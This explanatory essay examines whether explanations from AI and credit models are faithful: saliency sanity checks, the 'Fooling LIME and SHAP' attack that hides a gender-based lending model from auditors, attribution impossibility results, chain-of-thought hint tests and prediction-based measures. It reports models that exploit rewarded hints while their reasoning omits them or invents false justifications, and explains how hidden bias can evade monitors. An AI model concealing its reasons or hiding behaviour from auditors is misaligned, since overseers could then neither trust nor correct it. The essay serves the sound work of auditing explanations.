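Any method that explains what a network has learned should give very different highlights in both checks. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their highlights hardly changed even when the parameters were random. A third group, which includes Integrated Gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several layers, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had broken down. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any information from the model, produced similar pictures.

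A method that passes these checks could still be unfaithful in subtler ways, but they are easy to run and work for any kind of explanation. A lender could train a second model on shuffled repayment records and see whether its bar charts look like the original model's.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit the unnatural inputs that these methods create. They built a lending model that decided solely by gender, then disguised it:

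1. They trained a detector to tell real applications from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP produces.
2. When the detector saw a real application, the biased model decided.
3. When it saw an altered copy, a harmless model decided, using only loan payments as a share of income.

On the German loan data, LIME's explanations ranked the harmless factor first for 91% of the test applicants. The disguise moved gender out of first place in SHAP's explanations for 85%. The disguised model built to fool LIME made the same decision as the biased model for every real applicant, but the version built to fool SHAP did so for only 80% because its detector made mistakes. In two other datasets, similar models that decided by race fooled LIME on every test case.

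The attack has to be deliberate, and it failed when the detector couldn't distinguish real cases from altered ones. Testing with realistic inputs therefore gives more accurate results and makes the model's real behaviour harder to hide. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence that combines the two methods. Without such a defence, an officer who sees no postcode on the screen can't tell whether the model didn't use it, the method failed to detect its use or someone hid it.

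### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, which applies even when developers are honest. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between this output and the average over a comparison set. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects, each factor's score depends only on that factor's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

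The theorem concerns questions about what a model does near a particular case, such as whether a slightly lower debt ratio would reduce the applicant's score. It makes two assumptions:

- The factor can vary around the applicant's value, and the comparison set includes values outside that neighbourhood.
- The possible models are varied enough to include ones that behave in either of the ways in question near the applicant, and that follow simple straight-line patterns elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

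Under these assumptions, any rule for answering the question from the scores alone satisfies:

*sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1*

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. No such rule can guarantee better results than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for each.

For example, suppose two models use only the debt ratio. Both give an applicant a score of 0.80, and both average 0.60 over all applicants. SHAP must then attribute 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 to the debt ratio in both models. Yet near the applicant's debt ratio, one model's score could rise with debt while the other's falls, as long as the models' scores at other debt ratios keep the averages equal. A reader couldn't tell from the 0.20 whether slightly more debt would raise or lower the applicant's score.

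This worst-case result doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, and it doesn't make SHAP's comparison with the average wrong. Explanation methods might also work better on real models than on the theorem's counterexamples, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images. For a lender, these experiments are more worrying than the theorem, although they are weaker evidence about credit models that use decision trees instead of neural networks.

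Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and running the model many times to find out. In one example with 10 factors, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to small changes more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, assuming a known limit on how sharply the output can change. This would take little computing time for most loan models, since in 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 runs, in under three seconds on a laptop. To test the postcode's effect on a decision, a lender could rerun the application with every postcode it serves and count how many lead to approval.

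### Can an attribution show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular explanation methods can't establish that a decision was mistaken, which is different from knowing what drove it. They consider an applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved the chance of approval, and who finds this absurd. If the applicant is right, the model's estimate is wrong for some application close to this one, but its estimate for this applicant may still be correct. Most models make some errors, so an error on a nearby application is a weak reason to overturn a refusal.

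Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactual explanations and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the output almost always stays the same. Both can show that the model makes a wrong decision for someone similar to the applicant, but not that it did so for the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues are even more doubtful about Shapley values, which depend heavily on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. For example, if a clerk typed an applicant's debts incorrectly, telling the applicant that lower debts would have led to approval doesn't reveal the mistake.

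The argument is sound, but an officer doesn't always need proof that a refusal was wrong. A suspicious explanation may be a good enough reason to look at a file again, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that it can be a starting point. Their argument does limit what the officer can conclude from the removal test. The fall to 0.45 shows that the refusal depended on the postcode, but it doesn't show that the applicant would repay. If postcodes predict repayment, the refusal could be right by the lender's own standard, and the objection would be to using postcodes at all.

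Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The first is disagreement among equally good models. If a lender could just as reasonably have trained any of 100 models, and 30 would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse, then at least 30 are wrong, whichever decision is right. A model picked at random would therefore have at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

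The second is important information that the model never considered, such as proof of a new job. The third is incorrect data, if correcting it would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to be able to rerun the model with different details so they can find out. In the loan case, an applicant who proved that the missed payment was a bookkeeping error might correct it and still see 0.80, because the credit rating would also reflect the error until someone corrected the rating too.

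## Does a model's written reasoning leave out what drove its answer?

Testers can check a language model's written reasoning by changing either the question or the reasoning and running the model again. In a hint test, they look for causes of the answer that the reasoning omits. They add a clue to the question, keep the cases where the clue changed the answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions it. In a text intervention, they check whether the reasoning had any effect on the answer. They damage the reasoning, leave the question unchanged, and see whether the answer changes. Because the two tests measure different things, the same reasoning can pass one and fail the other.

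### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced hint tests, in which they added suggestions to models' prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the worked examples so that the right answers followed a pattern. The suggestions changed many answers, but the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned them, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

Young's own study uses a more recent version of the test. It covers 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions, many of them graduate-level science. For each model and question, the test has four steps:

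1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick a wrong answer at random and ask again, with a hint that points to it.
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In other hints, the answer was hidden in what looked like the question's metadata, described as the one an automated grader expected, or presented as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key.

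The third step matters most, because it gives the tester a known cause to look for. But a model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance. Any change to a prompt can make a model switch if it was already close to choosing another answer, and with four options, a model that switched at random would land on the hinted answer about a third of the time. In those cases, the reasoning isn't at fault for leaving out the hint, because what the hint said didn't cause the switch. Testers can estimate how common these chance switches are by counting switches to the other options.

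### How often the reasoning mentions the hint

Anthropic's April 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* has the best-known figures on how often a model's written reasoning discloses what drove its answer. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. For a group of more troubling hints, including one about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

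In a second experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings their reasoning mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. Often it gave an invented argument for the wrong answer instead, which made the account false and not just incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes another kind of false account, in which models used hints in a question but wrote that they saw none.

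Young's rates are higher, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 69.7% across all cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since Anthropic tested it, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The higher figure is therefore poor evidence that models' written reasoning now discloses more of what influences their answers.

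A model's parameter count explained very little of the variation. Two 32-billion-parameter models scored 56% and 81%. The type of hint mattered more, and its effect differed between models. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning acknowledged the hint about the grader in 96% of the cases where that hint worked, but acknowledged the hint about the professor in only 24% of the cases where that one worked. A lender that wants to know whether a model would disclose its use of postcodes would have to test postcodes, because an average over other hints can't show this.

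### Thinking text and final answers

Many recent models write a long "thinking" text and then a final answer for the user. Young compared the two in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), using the same models and questions. In 10,506 cases where the model had followed a hint, a program searched both texts for words associated with that hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
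|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used such a word in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its 819 final answers. Qwen3.5-27B showed this mismatch in only about 20% of cases.

The gap is large, but it may exaggerate how much the models conceal. The search terms included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in a long text unrelated to the hint. The prompt also told the model to select one answer, so a short reply might give no reasons. Young suspects that the gap comes from training rather than deliberate deception. Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not encourage it to repeat in the answer what it wrote while thinking.

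A loan officer who sees only the final text would miss most of the disclosures. A lender could catch some of them by keeping the thinking text and searching it for factors that the final text omits, but this wouldn't help when neither text mentions the hint.

### What counts as a mention

Disclosure rates also depend on who or what reads the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave the same 10,276 texts to three automated classifiers:

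- A list of 38 search patterns, which looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgements in 74.4% of the texts.
- The same list, followed by a panel of three language models for texts that matched no pattern, found them in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found them in 69.7%.

The last two disagreed most about hints that put social pressure on the model.

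| Hint | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Automated grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |

Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis of the chemistry, it also arrives at B. The pattern list counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the text presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. Young considers both readings defensible.

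The stricter reading seems better for someone who has to sign a decision. In all these cases the model changed its answer to match the hint, so an explanation that attributes the answer to independent analysis probably misdescribes what happened. The looser reading may be enough for someone who only needs a warning sign, since a reader who sees the professor's name can ask what the answer would have been without it.

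The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when the patterns and panel classified the texts, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 did, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Nobody labelled the texts by hand, so the study can't show which classifier was more accurate.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did check their classifier, a language model, against labels they assigned themselves in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. The classifier agreed with their labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the texts that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the texts it flagged actually mentioned it. Agreement can be high despite such poor detection when mentions are rare, because the classifier is right whenever it answers "no" to a text without one.

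These problems make it hard to say whether the newest models disclose more. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) draws on developers' reports for models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, and found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report it systematically in its safety reports. A buyer can't tell from these reports whether a new model would do better than the 12 that Young tested. A common test is possible, since Mayne and colleagues, working outside the companies, have evaluated 18 frontier models.

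### Damaging the reasoning

Text interventions don't need a classifier to interpret the reasoning, because the tester only has to see whether the answer changed. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four of them and tried them on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters:

- **Cutting it short.** They stopped the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer was already the same after one sentence, the rest probably didn't affect it.
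- **Adding a mistake.** They altered one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- **Replacing it with dots.** If the model did just as well with a row of dots, the benefit of reasoning might come from extra computation and not from the words.
- **Paraphrasing.** If rewording made the answers worse, the original wording might have carried information that readers couldn't see.

In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the error, got 6%, and chose 4.67% from the options. The question still contained the right figure, so the model was relying on the altered reasoning.

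On other questions, the model relied on its reasoning much less. The reasoning changed its answer less than 10% of the time across three sets of school science questions, compared with more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model could already answer 96% of the easiest science questions without writing anything, but only 28% of the algebra problems. Dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the experiments gave no sign of hidden computation or coded wording. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning.

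Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran a similar test on 16 newer models, deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. Deleting any single sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answers to medical questions less than 2% of the time, and GPT-5.4's answers about whether a review was positive or negative 0.1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty describe such reasoning as decorative.

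That conclusion doesn't follow from the deletions alone. Kimi-K2.5 obviously needed its written reasoning on one set of maths problems, since it solved 96% with it and 2% when it had to answer directly. Yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty recognise this and put Kimi in a separate category, where the structure helps but particular steps are interchangeable. A simpler explanation is that the remaining text can still contain what the model needs. If one sentence multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and the next gives the result as 7.2%, the model can read off the answer without the first sentence.

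A high score can mislead too. On the reviews, OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer 88% of the time when a sentence of its reasoning was deleted, which Basu and Chakraborty treat as a sign of genuine reasoning. But when they gave o4-mini just one of its sentences, it reached its original answer only 1.6% of the time, far less often than if it had guessed between the two possible answers. The edited text may often have stopped the model from giving a usable answer, which would also inflate the 88%.

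*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested a score that measures how much a model's answer shifts when the tester removes its reasoning. The score ranked two models in the wrong order, judged by an outside criterion of faithfulness. A lender should be wary of a vendor that offers a single score of this kind as proof of faithfulness.

### Removing a step from the model's weights

If the reasoning mentions that metals conduct heat and a tester cuts that line, the model still knows the fact and may use it anyway. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the model's parameters, also called weights. Their test works as follows:

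1. Have the model write its reasoning and answer a question.
2. Split the reasoning into sentences.
3. Train a copy of the model to make one of those sentences less likely, while keeping its other output as close to the original as possible.
4. Ask the copy the same question, without letting it write any reasoning.
5. Repeat with a fresh copy for each sentence.

Tutek and colleagues count the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes for at least one sentence. In four small open models, the training lowered the average probability of the targeted sentence by between 19% and 72%, depending on the model and the questions. They also checked whether the training had damaged the models more generally. At least about 95% of the answers to other questions from the same set stayed the same, and scores on a general exam fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

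By this measure, between 22% and 71% of the reasoning was faithful, compared with between 16% and 65% when the test inserted a mistake into the text. The unlearning test showed more faithful reasoning in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, so tests that only edit the text may underestimate how much of the written reasoning matches what the model uses.

Tutek and colleagues regard their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. If the answer does not change after unlearning, the reasoning may have been unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had another valid way to reach the same answer.

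People also rated how strongly each step supported the answer. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. A loan officer who judges reasoning by how well each line supports the conclusion would therefore be poor at identifying which lines affected the model's answer.

The test uses only questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning, so it can't show whether a model followed its written steps on problems where it needed them. It also requires access to the model's weights, which a lender that rents a model from a vendor wouldn't have. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that scores based on editing the text and scores based on unlearning are related, but asymmetrically, so developers can't assume that improving one kind of faithfulness will improve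 the other.

### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava ran both kinds of test on the same reasoning. They planted hints in questions for three small models, and in every set-up at least 80% of the reasoning that should have mentioned the hint didn't. Most researchers would call that reasoning unfaithful. But when they replaced this reasoning with dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many set-ups, and 60% of the time in one. When they applied Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test to one of the models, at least half of the testable reasoning passed. The results were similar after they excluded any text that contained the hint's own words, which matters because their classifier missed many mentions of the hint.

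Some researchers conclude that an omission shows a model's written reasoning is incomplete but doesn't prove that it is unfaithful, since what the model did write may still correctly describe part of its computation.

In another experiment, the researchers took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of the professor hint but that didn't mention the professor. They gave the model this reasoning with the original question, without the hint, and this made the hinted answer more likely. The hint had therefore worked partly by slanting the written argument, so the argument wasn't just a justification added afterwards.

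This is a good reply to the claim that such reasoning has no effect on the answer, but it shouldn't reassure a loan officer. Suppose a language model wrote the recommendation in the invented loan case, and the applicant's postcode led it to describe the missed payment more harshly. The harsh description would be a real cause of the refusal, but the officer wouldn't know that the postcode had slanted it.

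Zaman and Srivastava also found that some omissions disappear if the model gets more attempts. With 16 samples of its reasoning, one model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, although the other two stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference to these three models when the hint was in metadata or in visual marks beside the answers. An officer normally reads only one sample and would miss a disclosure in another. A lender could generate many samples for the same file and list every factor that appears in any of them.

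A factor mentioned in the reasoning also may not have influenced the answer. A model may bring up the professor only to check its finished answer against the professor's. Hint tests avoid most of this problem by keeping only the cases where the answer changed, but an officer with a single file has no second run to compare. If the reasoning mentions the applicant's postcode, the officer has a reason to ask for a second run.

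### Easy hints and hard problems

Copying a hinted answer takes so little work that a model can do it without writing anything down, though it might need to write out the steps of a long calculation. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions weren't hard enough to require written reasoning, and suggests that on harder tasks a model might have to reveal how it reached its answer.

In one of Anthropic's own results, disclosure was lower on harder questions, which seems to contradict this. But a harder question doesn't make the hint harder to use. It may make the model more likely to use the hint, because the model has less chance of finding the answer by itself. Disclosure should depend on how much work it takes to use the hidden influence, and using a planted answer always takes very little.

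Anthropic also tested whether training Claude on difficult maths and coding problems would make it disclose its use of hints more often. The disclosure rate first rose by 63% relative to its starting point on one set of questions and by 41% on the other, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. Learning to rely on written reasoning for hard problems evidently didn't teach the model to report hints reliably.

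A low disclosure rate for hints is therefore weak evidence that a model could hide a long plan, and a model's dependence on its reasoning in algebra is weak evidence that it would disclose a shortcut. A postcode is much more like a hint than an algebra problem, because it is a single fact that can change a decision without any written steps. The lender should therefore expect the kind of omissions found in hint tests.

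A lender could check for omissions by taking a sample of past applications, changing only the postcode, and counting how often the reasoning mentioned the postcode when the recommendation flipped. A text intervention, which edits the reasoning itself, would be less useful here. If deleting the sentence about the debt ratio changed the recommendation, the reasoning would pass the test even though it had left out the postcode.

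Even the hint test would detect the influence of postcodes only because someone had thought to test for it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look for hidden influences without planting any. They map which earlier steps each step logically needs, then measure how far the model's predictions also depend on earlier steps outside that map. This can reveal undisclosed dependence within the reasoning, but not an influence that goes straight from the question to the answer. In their experiments on maths and multi-step questions, the model tended to be less certain of answers with more undisclosed dependence, but those answers were not consistently more likely to be wrong. A lender therefore can't use a model's record of correct recommendations as evidence that its reasoning is faithful.

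## Does an explanation let someone predict what the model will do?

In a prediction test, an observer reads the model's explanation of one decision and guesses what the model will decide in a similar case. If the explanation describes the model's real reasons, the guesses should be more accurate than guesses made without it. Unlike a hint test, a prediction test doesn't require planting a particular influence.

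Mayne and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this test will also stay useful for longer than tests that plant hints. Newer models increasingly ignore the hints, which leaves fewer cases to study, but any model should change its answer when the relevant facts change.

### Measuring the gain

The test has five steps:

1. Give the model a case and record its answer and explanation.
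2. Choose a similar case.
3. Show an observer both cases and the model's first answer, and ask what the model will answer in the similar case.
4. Show the observer the explanation too, and ask again.
5. Run the model on the similar case and check both predictions.

The observer is usually another language model, called a predictor. The third step is needed because a predictor can often do well without any explanation, for instance by assuming that similar cases get the same answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure how much the explanation adds, as a share of the most it could add. They call this Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

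*NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

Suppose a predictor correctly predicts a loan model's decisions on 70 of 100 similar applications without explanations and 78 with them. NSG is (0.78 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.27, so the explanations removed about 27% of the errors. The same eight-point rise from a starting accuracy of 0.90 would give an NSG of 0.80, because only ten points were left to gain. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction right, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

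### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, which were current in January 2026, on seven sets of questions. Six sets asked for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The seventh asked whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each set supplied 1,000 pairs of similar questions, or 7,000 in all, and five language models acted as predictors. These are the results for five of the models:

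| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors. The first two rows of the table show the lowest and highest scores. Even the best explanations left almost two-thirds of the predictors' errors in place. Only a minority of those errors were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For example, Qwen 3 32B's explanations scored 35.6%, while a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 77.8%.

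Larger models in the Qwen 3 family scored better, but the proprietary models showed no such trend, and a small open model scored highest. So a lender can't assume that a more capable model will give better explanations of its own decisions.

Average NSG was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, so a predictor would have done better to ignore its explanations there.

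### Explanations that left every predictor wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. Across the ten models they give figures for, the rate of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The term is slightly too strong, since some of those predictors would have been wrong without the explanation too.

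In the first version of the driving dilemma, for example, driving straight on meant hitting a barrier and killing the men inside the car, while swerving meant killing women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, explaining that a car should generally keep to its path and shouldn't deliberately hit pedestrians when it could hit the barrier. Yet it swerved when the men and women changed places. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

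The researchers recorded only one answer to each version, so their results can't show whether each model cared about the victims' sex and concealed it, or had no firm preference and switched by chance. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that its choice was arbitrary, but checking that would require repeated runs.

In a second example, closer to lending, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. It said yes for a white woman who was an executive and had never married. In its explanation, it gave her occupation as the dominant factor and didn't mention her race or marital status. It said no for an otherwise identical woman who was Black and divorced.

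Omissions like this one don't seem typical. In the income questions, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the factors most relevant to the task, rather than trying to hide social bias. That is mildly reassuring about the models in general, but it wouldn't help an officer decide whether to sign the executive's file.

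### The choice of similar cases and predictors

Mayne and colleagues chose similar cases from real records, each differing from the original in at most two details. Inventing cases can produce impossible ones. When they tried an earlier method that changes one detail at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

Test cases can also differ too much from the original question. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and is then asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, so the question tests general knowledge rather than the explanation. In an experiment with Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell steadily as the researchers allowed more details to change.

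The explanation in the invented loan case might get a misleadingly high score by accident if all the similar applications came from the same postcode. It would do badly on pairs that differed only in postcode, because it gives the observer no reason to expect a different answer. So a lender worried about postcodes has to include such pairs in the test.

NSG also depends on the predictor. With the explanations, Qwen 3 32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. These gains correspond to NSGs of about 34% and 23%, so dividing by the room for improvement doesn't make different predictors comparable. Results from the five predictors still largely agreed on which models had the better explanations. Using NSG to compare models under the same predictors is therefore safer than treating 0.27 as a fixed property of an explanation.

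### Does prediction show anything about mechanism?

A high score doesn't prove that an explanation describes how the model works. As Rudin argued, an explanation can predict a model's outputs while being wrong about how the model produced them. Any sensible discussion of a case might also help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

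In one pair of cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited her low pay and junior post, given her age and education. For a second, similar employee who had a higher degree and had been there longer, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors correctly guessed both models' predictions for the second employee when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

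On average the difference was much smaller. A model's own explanations scored between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points higher than other models' explanations, depending on the model family. For GPT-5 models, for example, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

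The difference is statistically solid, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Borrowed explanations provided around nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the help was not specific to the model. The rest need not come from introspection. A model that tends to give weight to length of service will probably also tend to write about it, even if it has no access to how it reached a particular answer.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared feature attributions with models' own explanations. They gave three small open models 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage, and used GPT-5-mini as the predictor. To put the attributions into words, they inserted the most influential parts of the passage into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

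| Explanation | Rise in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Influential text reworded by a language model | About 2 |
| Most influential word | About 0 |

The reworded attributions were more fluent than the fixed sentences but much less useful. A lender that uses a language model to reword its explanations may therefore lose the information that made them useful.

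Chain of thought did best, but much of its advantage came from what it revealed about the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the observation that the passage had an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, so the predictor could tell that a question about when the Eastern office was founded had no answer. One model's reasoning also helped Hong and Roth predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models.

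Mayne and colleagues found the reverse ranking for Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to the user were more useful than their chains of thought. The difference may be due to the instructions, since Mayne and colleagues asked for a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors, whereas Hong and Roth asked for a concise justification. If so, a lender could improve its explanations by asking for more detail.

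Part of the gain came from learning that the model would stick to its answer, which is a more serious limit on what the gains mean for oversight. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, predictors without an explanation expected too many changes. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time. Reading the explanation reduced this to between 12% and 20%.

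An overseer usually cares more about the cases where the model's answer changes. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked at those cases separately for three small open models and found that reading the chain of thought made predictions 2 to 3 points less accurate. For example, Olmo 3 7B said that one patient didn't have diabetes, and its reasoning played down genetic risk. It said that a second patient, who differed only in genetic risk, did have diabetes. All three predictors had wrongly expected the same answer for both.

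This applies to the loan case, where a different postcode could reverse the refusal. An explanation that argues for refusal makes the decision look firm, so the officer is less likely to suspect that an omitted detail could reverse it.

### Training models to reason more briefly

Written reasoning takes time and money to produce, so developers train models to write less of it. The shorter text could be a worse guide to what the model will do if it leaves out important steps. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this with three training methods. One cut the model off at a fixed length, another rewarded it for matching a length given in the prompt, and the third rewarded it for reasoning more briefly than in its other attempts at the same problem.

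NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training setting. Training Olmo 3 7B to match a requested length shortened its reasoning by about 70% and cut NSG from 38.4% to about 21%. But rewarding Qwen 3 8B for being briefer than its other attempts shortened its reasoning by 65% and raised NSG from 29.8% to 33.1%.

The losses occurred mainly because the models became less consistent. Changes in NSG correlated at 0.87 with changes in how often a model repeated its usual answer, but at only 0.46 with changes in length. Before training, Olmo 3 7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After one version of the training, it answered yes for 91% of the diabetic group, about half of those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose.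 It still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk in its reasoning, but NSG on these questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

Whether that counts as a loss of fidelity depends on how fidelity is defined. Glucose may well have been the main cause of each answer, as the reasoning implied, but a reader could no longer predict what the model would say about the next patient. A lender would have to fix the erratic model itself, because better explanations can't make it predictable.

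A monitor that read only the chain of thought could generally detect when a user's views had swayed the answer, even when the reasoning was shortened by up to 70%. The exception was a set of medical questions that included a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular answer. On these questions, the monitor's detection score for Qwen 3 4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62 at the tightest length limit. The model's reasoning increasingly cited the colleagues as agreeing with its own clinical argument, so nothing in it indicated that they had caused the answer.

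### Can a system pass by construction?

Instead of testing explanations after the fact, developers can build a system whose explanation comes from the same calculation as its decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents such a system, VERDICT, which decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. It relies on a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. VERDICT works as follows:

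1. Language models translate the trial's entry criteria into formal conditions, such as "age at least 18", joined by "and", "or" and "not".
2. They look up each condition in the patient's record. If the record doesn't mention it, a stated policy may supply a default value. Otherwise the value stays unknown.
3. The solver checks whether the patient can meet all the criteria. It gives unknown values the benefit of the doubt and lists them as assumptions.
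4. The solver finds the smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the decision. These are the pivotal conditions.
5. A language model writes up the result for a clinician, without changing the decision.

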